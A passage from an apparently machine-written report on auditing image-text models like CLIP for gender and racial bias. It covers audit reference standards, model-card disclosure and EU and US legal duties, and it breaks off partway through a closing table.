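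| Reference | Women's reference share | Skew for women | Skew for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| Workforce | 20% | 0.41 | −0.13 |
| Collection | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The same page shows too few women, too many women or exactly the right number.

The strongest argument for equal shares is that the query "engineer" names no gender and stock photographs help shape the public's idea of an engineer. Today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion, and a service that copies its proportions helps preserve them. Equal shares also give customers more choice. The standard works less well for race, because hardly any country's population divides equally into seven groups.

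The best argument for using the workforce as the benchmark is accuracy. People's estimates of who does a job shift somewhat towards the pictures they see, so a page of images that matches the real workforce won't mislead them. Workforce data also gives an auditor an outside figure that the company can't choose to suit itself. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of image generators in which only eight of 43 occupations came within 5% of American workforce figures. But there are no workforce figures for "happy person" or "thief", and an international service would have to decide which country's workforce to use.

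The best argument for using the collection as the reference is that it isolates the search engine's effect. If 30% of the relevant pictures show women and 30% of the results do, the engine has treated the pictures evenly, and photographers have had an equal chance of a sale whether they photographed women or men. The weakness is that an engine could pass even if its collection had almost no pictures of female engineers. The auditor must also use the share among relevant pictures, not the whole collection, and people should judge which pictures are relevant. If the image-text model makes that judgement, its own associations will affect the reference.

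Some researchers use both standards. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared image results on four platforms with labour statistics and with equal shares. Papers name these standards inconsistently. Smith and colleagues use "demographic parity" for equal shares, while *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) uses the near-synonym "statistical parity" for matching the underlying pool. An audit should therefore always state the reference share as a number.

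For the photo service, the collection's share is the right reference for diagnosing the model but not for deciding whether to launch. The launch decision affects what customers and the public will see, so it needs a target the company is prepared to defend. For gender in occupation queries, equal shares within a wide band seem the better default, because the service supplies illustrations and doesn't claim to report statistics. A news archive might reasonably choose a different target.

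### Setting pass levels before testing

Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a product has to be but don't answer the question, and most later work doesn't either. Smith and colleagues found that audits of image generators commonly measure how far results are from a stated ideal, but give no rule for deciding when a result is good enough. A company that sees its results before choosing a rule will be tempted to choose one that the results satisfy.

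A pass rule needs an acceptable range and a way to handle uncertainty. Suppose the company decides that men's pooled share in occupation queries must lie between 40% and 60%. It is safer to pass the product only if the whole uncertainty interval lies inside that range. If the product failed only when the whole interval lay outside, a small audit with a wide interval would pass almost anything. With 56% men, the 50-query audit (49% to 63%) would be inconclusive, but the product would pass the 200-query audit (53% to 59%), so the company has a reason to run a larger audit.

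Rare, serious failures need a different rule. If an audit finds no offensive tags on 3,000 pictures of people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 1,000 offensive tags on a million such pictures. Since the audit can't rule this out, the company might do better to remove words such as "gorilla" from the tags it allows on any picture that contains a person.

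Current standards support early decisions but leave much of their content to the company. An ISO/IEC technical specification (2024) calls for acceptance criteria from the start and re-evaluation later. It covers classification and regression, so it fits the tagging feature better than the search ranking. An older ISO/IEC report, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted as *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use.

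The IEEE 7003 standard (IEEE, 2024) includes criteria for choosing test data and guidance on stating the uses for which a system has been validated. Its central document is a "bias profile", which records decisions about bias, risk assessments and fixes throughout the system's life, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The audit plan, with its queries and pass levels, would fit naturally in this profile.

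A European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for that draft from the German standards body DIN, says the standard covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Under that wording, a company that never specifies what bias it wants to avoid has little to test against. The final text could come quickly, since CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that certain AI standards can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. If this one skips it, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

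### Testing the whole product, again and again

An image-text model that passes an audit on its own can still produce a skewed page of results. The auditors should measure each group's share of the relevant pictures in the collection, of the 500 candidates and of the first page. Suppose women make up 35% of the engineers in the collection, 33% of the candidates and 18% of the first page. The ranking model is then the main cause of the skew, and adjusting the image-text model would achieve little. If women were already only 18% of the candidates, the auditors should examine the image-text model instead.

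Even at this stage, human review can catch problems that metrics miss. Before each launch at Pinterest, Silva and colleagues showed a diverse group of employees the old and new results side by side and asked them to rate their diversity and relevance. For launches abroad, a team that knew the local markets also reviewed the results. The photo service could do the same and ask reviewers to look for the kind of portrayal in the "construction worker" example.

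The company should repeat the audit after any change to the model, the index or the ranking rule. The index is the stored list of embeddings for the collection, so it changes whenever the service adds pictures. Buying 200,000 photographs from a supplier whose pictures of engineers mostly show men could shift the results without any change to the software. Retraining the ranking model on recent sales could also shift them. Running the same queries before and after a change makes the comparison more precise, because differences between queries cancel out. Adding a few new queries each time helps catch a system that engineers have tuned to the old ones.

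### Who should run it

Raji and colleagues favour internal audits mainly because employees can see the training data, earlier versions of the model and internal documents, and can test before the public is exposed to harm. They admit that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The auditors should therefore not work for the product team and should report to someone who can delay the launch. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks, producing records that outside auditors can use.

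Researchers disagree about how much access outside auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of model and lets auditors test what the system does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

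An outsider with only the photo service's search box can measure the skew that customers see, if the company allows thousands of automated queries. To tell whether the model or the collection is responsible, the outsider also needs each group's share of a random sample of the collection, and either the embeddings or a test copy of the service that accepts a balanced set of pictures. The model's weights are necessary only for tracing an association to particular parts of the network. Outsiders also need the version numbers of the model, index and ranking rule to know whether two audits tested the same product. Before release there is no public search box, so an outside audit depends on the company providing a test copy and leaving enough time to act on the findings.

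## What developers disclose about released models

Companies choosing an image-text model and outside auditors usually have to rely on what the developer publishes. The main source is normally the model card, a short public document describing the model's intended uses, testing and limits.

### What model cards and datasheets were meant to do

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* so that companies could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy before adopting one. They also hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. A card of one or two pages lists the developer, the version, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and the data. It also reports test results for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals.

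The argument for testing combinations of race and gender comes from a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many White women as secretaries and many Black men for factory jobs. Because it hired many women and many Black people, the judges found no discrimination against Black women.

One of the paper's sample cards covers a smile detector. Its results by group show that the detector was often wrong when it labelled older men as smiling, which an overall accuracy figure would hide. The format suits CLIP less well because CLIP's users write their own labels, whereas a smile detector has two possible answers, one of them correct. A card for CLIP therefore has to specify the words used in each test. Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to state any cut-off, ideally with a slider that shows the results at other values.

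In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that datasets come with a document modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. Its questions range from why someone created the dataset to who maintains it. One is which groups of people the dataset identifies and in what proportions. The builders of a web dataset could truthfully answer "none", because alt-text comes without demographic labels. They would find it harder to avoid the question of whether anything about the data could lead to stereotyping in later uses. Girrbach and colleagues supplied much of the answer for LAION-400M in 2025, four years after the dataset's release.

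### Four model cards and a commercial service

The table compares four model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The cards are OpenAI's *Model Card* for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16*, Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m* and Meta's *PE Core B16 224*, which covers the company's Perception Encoder.

| | OpenAI | LAION | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
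| Permitted uses | Research only; surveillance and face recognition always excluded | Same terms, copied from OpenAI | Labelling, search and use inside other models; no exclusions | Not stated |
| Training data | Web pages and existing datasets; no size given | Two billion English pairs from LAION-5B | WebLI, with no description | Mentions machine-made video data; image data not described |
| Groups tested | Perceived race, gender and age | None listed | None listed | None listed |
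| Measures and numbers for groups | Accuracy at recognising gender (above 96% for every race), race (about 93%) and age (about 63%) | None | None | None |
| Known failures | Counting, fine distinctions, offensive labels for people | Possible disturbing content in the data | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI's card is the oldest of the four and has the most information about bias, but its numbers cover only how well CLIP recognises gender, race and age. For the crime-related and non-human labels, the card mentions "significant disparities" without specifying which groups received those labels most often, and refers readers to the CLIP paper.

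OpenAI's *Model Card* for the smaller ViT-B/32 version is almost word for word the same as the larger version's and repeats its accuracy figures. But the two versions can behave very differently, including in how unevenly they give crime labels to men and women.

LAION's model card repeats OpenAI's statement that "our safety assessment" found a strong need for testing on specific tasks, but OpenAI carried out that assessment on its own models, not LAION's. The card's "Training Procedure" section contains only the word "TODO". However, LAION identifies a dataset that anyone can study, warns that it is uncurated, and advises against using it for finished industrial products.

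*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports bias results that are missing from the text of Google's So400m card. One mid-sized model has a "representation bias" of 7.3%, compared with 35.5% for its predecessor. This measures how far a model departs from an even split when it matches pictures of random objects with "men" or "women", so the older model chose "men" about 85.5% of the time. The paper also reports that smaller models tend to be more biased, and that accuracy by household income and world region improved little or not at all. A company choosing the smallest SigLIP 2 model would want to know all of these results.

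Google balanced the training data partly to weaken links between gender and occupation, but neither of the paper's two fairness measures tests whether those links became weaker. The measures cover random objects and accuracy by income or region.

Meta's card is mostly benchmark scores and code. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes developing the training method on 2.3 billion image-text pairs, selected with a procedure from MetaCLIP, an earlier Meta model. The card doesn't include this information. According to Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14*, the MetaCLIP team didn't write a card, so Hugging Face's staff wrote one.

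Amazon sells access to a model that turns text, pictures and video into embeddings for search. AWS's developer page, *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, lists the technical details and refers readers to a separate service card for information on development and performance. AWS describes the model as proprietary in that card, *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025), and recommends that customers test it on their own content for each use.

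That is good advice, because bias varies with the pictures and the queries. But if Amazon's customers had only their own tests, each would have to repeat work that the developer could do once. AWSInsider's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings Unifies Text, Image, Video and Audio Search* (2025) also mentions safety filters and fairness features in Bedrock, the platform where Amazon offers the model. A filter can block offensive content, but a customer still needs measurements to know whether a search for "engineer" favours pictures of men.

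### OpenAI's warning and CLIP's popularity

In its model card for CLIP, OpenAI describes "any deployed use case of the model", commercial or not, as "currently out of scope". It advises against even a trial image search unless the user has tested the model thoroughly on a fixed list of labels. OpenAI says this testing is needed because CLIP's performance varies so much with the choice of labels.

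The card dates the model to January 2021 and still included the word "currently" in mid-2026. At that time, Hugging Face counted about 23.7 million downloads a month for ViT-B/32 and 6.4 million for ViT-L/14. These figures don't measure deployment, because researchers also download the models and automated software may fetch the same file repeatedly. Still, it is hard to attribute a combined 30 million downloads a month to research alone.

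There are also direct signs of commercial use. Pinterest used OpenAI's CLIP to filter PinCLIP's training data. In 2023, NVIDIA offered CLIP in its online catalogue with a notice to anyone testing it that "you assume the risk of any harm". The notice protects the supplier without helping customers work out which harms to test for.

Adopters may pay more attention to a model's licence than to its card. Superlinked, a company that runs embedding models for customers, notes that OpenAI's cards limit CLIP to research and that OpenAI's Hugging Face pages show no licence. LAION's models have the permissive MIT licence, and Superlinked concludes that this difference decides which models to use commercially. LAION's card for ViT-B/16, however, repeats OpenAI's warning against deployment in full. Superlinked's advice takes OpenAI's card into account but apparently gives the same warning from LAION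 less weight than the licence.

A licence grants legal permission to use a model, while an out-of-scope statement is a judgement about whether the use is safe. When the two conflict, a company under pressure to launch has an obvious reason to rely on the licence. A blanket warning is also easy to dismiss because it applies equally to a holiday photo album and a recruitment tool. Companies would find it easier to follow, and harder to ignore, a specific warning such as "do not apply animal labels to pictures of people".

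### How complete are model cards?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 43% of the 74,970 models had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. It used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
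| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The share of model cards with a limitations section was falling, and fewer than a third of these sections discussed limitations of the model itself. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the format around separate results for each group.

Smaller studies of more recent cards found higher rates. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 60% covered bias and fairness, though often superficially, while more than 90% described the model's architecture. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 cards for popular models had an explicit section on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The studies chose their cards and defined their categories differently, so these figures don't establish that documentation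 has improved since 2022. The 18 cards were also unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words, compared with 450 to 480 for popular models in general.

Dataset documentation seems no better. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) found that most of the dataset cards it collected from Hugging Face were incomplete.

The information a model card does include may also be unreliable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others got when using the models. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

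### Do cards change what adopters do?

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. One of them wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the comparison models. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% interval, 11% to 47%), while the comparison models had no significant change.

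The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak because the holiday, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks of both uploads. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also measured popularity, which is a poor measure of whether adopters followed the advice. If a hospital rejected an unsuitable model after reading its card, the card would have worked, but the model would have fewer downloads. A better test would give developers a choice of two image-text models for a product, show half of the developers a card with results by group, and record which model they chose and what they tested. Without such evidence, the main argument for better cards is that adopters need to see results before they can act on them.

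### Why developers disclose less

Legal exposure is one reason for developers not to run or publish bias tests. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can create legal risks for the organisation that publishes it. The same must be true of a published test in which a model labels Black people as animals, because a claimant could quote it in court. A company that doesn't run the test avoids creating results that it might have to hand over.

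Withholding test results offers limited protection for open models, because anyone can download the model and run the test. OpenAI reported its own results in 2021, and outside researchers have since tested many models whose developers reported nothing. The case for withholding results is stronger for a closed service, where outsiders can test less. But customers of a closed service are also less able to find the problem themselves, so withholding the results leaves them more exposed.

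Gebru and colleagues revised their datasheet questions to make disclosure easier. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about compliance with factual ones that don't require a legal judgement. Product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the datasheet. For an image-text model, this suggests putting results by group next to the ImageNet score instead of in a separate ethics section. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites another study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented, so leaving the choice entirely to them is risky.

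Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding training data than test results, because knowing how often a model labels men "thief" doesn't help a competitor copy it. Even when the data is proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to disclose at least the basic proportions of each group and anything else that could indicate which biases the model has learned. Some companies have disclosed much more. Meta, for example, released MetaCLIP's data selection and training code and the distribution of its data, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Secrecy also can't explain why the SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder model cards leave out facts that Google and Meta published in their own papers.

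Openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. Researchers have found slurs, crime associations and skewed demographics in LAION's datasets because LAION made them available for inspection. OpenAI states in CLIP's model card that it will not release the training data, so outsiders cannot run the same checks. A reader who compared the published criticism might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's data are cleaner. Requiring every developer to report the same few facts would reduce this disadvantage. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares existing cards with a September 2025 draft standard for documenting datasets and models. That standard could eventually provide a common list of facts to report.

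Documentation also takes time. Each detailed card in the download experiment took about 40 minutes to write, not including any tests. A basic bias test takes little computation compared with training. OpenAI's used 10,000 pictures, while Google trained SigLIP 2 on 40 billion examples. Labelling the people in the pictures reliably and choosing suitable words take more effort than running the test, though a developer can reuse the labels and words for later models.

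Automation could help with the routine parts of disclosure. Model-building tools automatically filled in about 85% of the environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found. Training software could add a standard set of bias results in the same way. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make people think about their data. Software can calculate a rate, but developers still have to decide which uses to warn against.

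### Minimum contents

The evidence supports disclosing at least nine items. If a developer omits any one of them, a reader could miss a problem that researchers have already found in a real model or dataset.

| What to document | What would otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Separate results for each released version | Men filled 78% of the top 100 places for "dermatologist" with one version of OpenAI's CLIP and 24% with another |
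| All labels, prompts and cut-offs used in the tests | Adding the label "child" cut offensive labels for children aged three to nine from 35.0% to 4.3% |
| Tests of association as well as accuracy | CLIP sorted Members of Congress by gender without error, but attached words about appearance more often to women |
| Rates or raw differences beside every summary score, with the level expected by chance | An effect size of 1.47 for occupations came from a difference in similarity of only 0.006 |
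| Results for combinations of groups | Indian women made up more than half of the top 100 faces for "homemaker" in an OpenCLIP model |
| Results for both portraits and everyday scenes | One removal method cut gender skew by about 30% to 60% on portraits, but by 7% at most on pictures of people at work |
| Results for each supported language | One multilingual model gave non-human labels to 0.39% of people with English prompts and 3.76% with Xhosa prompts |
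| Data sources, filters, and which groups appear beside sensitive words | Middle Eastern people's share of pictures in LAION-400M was about three times as high beside crime words as overall |
| Products that the tests don't cover | Bias in ten image encoders did not significantly predict bias in the captioning systems built on them |

Only the data item requires a developer to reveal anything about how it built the model, and a company with proprietary data could report the proportions without releasing the pictures. The list omits an overall bias score because a model can do well on one association, language or type of picture and badly on another.

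The entries can be short. OpenAI could state in its card that, with a listed set of 21 labels, CLIP gave non-human labels to 14.4% of FairFace pictures of people perceived as Black and 4.9% of all FairFace pictures. It could warn in a second sentence that changing one label altered the results for children severalfold. A developer of a photo app would then know to test the app's own labels before launch.

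## Legal duties and checks by the organisation that deploys

A developer that publishes a free model seldom knows who will use it or for what, so the law places most duties on the companies that build or use products based on it. As of December 2026, those duties depend far more on the use than on the model. A company that runs a search service for stock photographs has almost no specific legal duty to test for stereotyped associations, while one that builds or uses a tool to rank job applicants has many, although the main European ones don't start until December 2027.

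Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A company that downloads CLIP, builds a hiring tool and sells it is the tool's provider, and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer. An employer that builds a hiring tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

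### When a system is high-risk in the EU

Short of an outright ban, the AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists the high-risk uses. They include recruiting or selecting people, which covers targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list doesn't include ordinary image search.

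The hiring category is broad. The European Commission's *Employment* lists tools that score applicants' spoken answers, systems that choose which social media users see a job advertisement, and platforms that rank self-employed people for customers. A freelance marketplace that ranked profile photographs by their match with "engineer" would probably be high-risk because it would be ranking self-employed people for customers.

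DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a hiring tool can be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even when a recruiter formally makes the decision. Some minor tools are exempt, such as one that only schedules interviews. The rules can also apply to an American or British company that assesses candidates based in the EU, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI*. These are readings of the law, and courts could disagree with them.

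### Bias duties and their new dates

The provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

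The provider of a hiring tool built on OpenAI's CLIP can examine any data it adds and test the finished tool, but it can't examine the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, because OpenAI never released them. It is unsettled how far the duty extends to the data behind a downloaded component, so a cautious provider would choose a model whose training data outsiders can inspect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties.

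| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work; duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data in bias checks | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
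| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The standard on bias was still a draft in November.

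The postponement also has a lasting effect. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without the required examination for bias. Replacing its image encoder would probably count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't give that example.

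Older laws still apply during the delay, so a rejected applicant can already rely on EU countries' bans on indirect discrimination in hiring. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

### Is CLIP a general-purpose model?

Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, providers must document their models for companies that build on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this documentation covers: intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements, and the type, origin and curation of the data. The list doesn't include test results by gender or race, so a provider could comply without giving deployers the information they most need about bias.

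CLIP probably falls outside these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. CLIP produces embeddings, so it does not meet the second condition.

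The original CLIP fails the first condition too. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each unit of input. The image encoder in ViT-L/14 has about 300 million parameters and splits a picture into 257 units, and OpenAI trained it on about 12.8 billion pictures, counting repeats:

$$6\times(3\times10^{8})\times257\times(1.28\times10^{10})\approx 6\times10^{21}$$

That is about 6% of the threshold, and the text encoder adds little. Larger successors come closer, but they don't generate text or pictures either.

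A model that fails the test can still count if it is unusually general and performs a wide range of tasks well. CLIP might count because developers use the same model to label pictures, run searches, filter datasets and supply the image encoder for chatbots. But the European Commission links generality mainly to language, which lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The argument against including CLIP seems stronger, though the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A chatbot that contains CLIP's image encoder may well qualify, because it writes text.

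### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Auditing a model for bias by race, religion or sexual orientation can involve what EU data protection law calls special categories of personal data, which companies normally may not process. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers of any AI system use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not require such audits.

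The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company uses strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names, and limits and records access.
- Other parties do not receive or get access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

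The first condition makes the choice of probe images a legal question as well as a scientific one. A company could argue that generated faces are inadequate because models can score them differently from real ones. The ban on sharing complicates outside audits, so it may be safest for the company to run the auditor's tests itself and hand over only totals for each group.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep such processing strictly necessary and well protected, as the National Law Review reports.

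### Large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated Pinterest, Facebook, Instagram and Google Search, among others, as subject to these duties. At least once a year, each must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to the right to non-discrimination, and consider how its recommender system contributes to them. It must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

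The law doesn't prescribe a test for stereotyped associations, so a platform's assessment could discuss discrimination in general terms without counting who appears in its results for "engineer". The duty to assess still gives regulators a reason to request those counts. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission also starts from these assessments when it examines AI built into such a platform, although it can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

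### Discrimination law in the United States

No general US federal law requires bias tests of AI systems. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whatever tools an employer uses; other laws cover age and disability. Title VII prohibits both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", where a neutral practice disadvantages a group and the employer can't show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Disparate impact is well suited to image-text models because it applies even if nobody intended the stereotyped association.

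In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to avoid relying on that form of liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. These changes make a federal investigation less likely, but an executive order can't repeal a statute, so employers still have the same legal duty and applicants can still sue.

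As passed in 2024, Colorado's broader AI law required developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to assess each system's impact and notify the people affected. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite, so an employer should check the current statute and start date before planning around the 2024 duties. In another order in December 2025, the president criticised the Colorado law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but that order can't cancel a state law either.

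### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, comes closest to making the tests in the research literature compulsory. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

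For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.67 and continue to use the tool. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, not as proof of discrimination.

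Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules let employers decide that a tool falls outside the law because a person has enough say in the decision. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to create transparency.

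A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement as well. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years. Enforcement that relies on complaints is unlikely to work when applicants don't know that a tool ranked them.

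### What the voluntary frameworks add

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should carry out human rights due diligence. It should identify the harm it might do, act on the findings, track whether the action worked and report publicly. It should deal with the most severe harms first. The principles are not themselves law, but they have influenced some national laws.

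They are most useful for dividing responsibility. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help repair it. If its product is only linked to harm through a business partner, it should use whatever influence it has. An employer that rejects women because of a skewed score causes harm, even if the skew began in CLIP. OpenAI may have contributed, depending on what it could foresee and what it did to prevent such use.

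The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is also voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: assigning responsibility ("govern"), describing the use and whom it could harm ("map"), testing ("measure"), and making decisions and monitoring ("manage"). The framework includes monitoring pre-trained models as part of normal maintenance and deciding whether a project should go ahead at all. It sets no limit on how much skew is acceptable.

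### Who answers for a free model

In practice, the company that builds or uses the product is responsible for most faults in a model it downloaded for free. The MIT licence, which covers LAION's models, disclaims any warranty. The deployer has no supplier to turn to for help and usually nobody to share the cost of a claim.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. But Article 25 exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If CLIP isn't one, the developer of an openly licensed version doesn't have to document it or make such an agreement with the hiring tool's provider, which leaves companies that use the model with less help.

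There is a good argument for this exemption. A university group that shares a model can't negotiate with every company that downloads it, and might stop sharing the model if the law required it to. The argument is weaker for OpenAI or Google, which could publish one set of test results for everyone.

A company can also take on a provider's duties by changing a product's purpose. If a recruiter used a stock-photo search system to rank applicants' portraits, the recruiter would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

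Similarly, under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. The rules provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

In the United States, a paid supplier may share liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a claim that a maker of hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. That theory would be hard to apply to a developer that only posted a model online.

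### A photo library's search

The stock-photo service from the audit example is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so most of its checks are voluntary. That could change if customers could book the photographers or models shown, because the ranking would then affect access to work, as in the Commission's example of self-employed service providers. It could also change if the software tagged people's apparent race, which might count as biometric categorisation. The Act lists biometric categorisation as high-risk and bans some forms of it.

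| Step | What the library should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | The exact model version, its licence, data sources and test results by group | Advice |
| Test | Its own queries and tags, with each group's share of the collection, the candidates and the first page | Advice |
| Test | Any use of sensitive personal data, against the conditions of Article 4a | Law in the EU |
| Contract | With a paid supplier: notice of model changes, permission to test, and a deadline for fixing faults | Advice |
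| Contract | With a free model: no contract is likely, so keep a copy of the tested version and name an employee responsible for it | Advice |
| Monitor | The same queries after each change, plus complaints from customers and the people pictured | Advice |
| Monitor | Whether staff understand the system well enough to use it | Support for staff is law in the EU |
| Stop | Any animal or crime tag on a person that staff can't reliably block | Advice |
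| Stop | Results outside the range the library chose before testing | Advice |

Skewed search results for "engineer" need not delay the whole service. The library could launch search for landscapes and objects while it corrects the results for people. Offensive tags are a stronger reason for delay, because a single one can do serious harm. A library large enough to fall under the Digital Services Act would also have to include these risks in its yearly assessment.

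### A tool that ranks applicants

Some tools that use an image-text model to rank job applicants by their photographs or recorded interviews are already illegal in the EU. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission applies the ban to recruitment. A tool that scored video frames against the phrase "an enthusiastic person" would very probably violate it. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

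| Step | What the employer should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Instructions for use, including the tool's known limits | Law in the EU from December 2027 |
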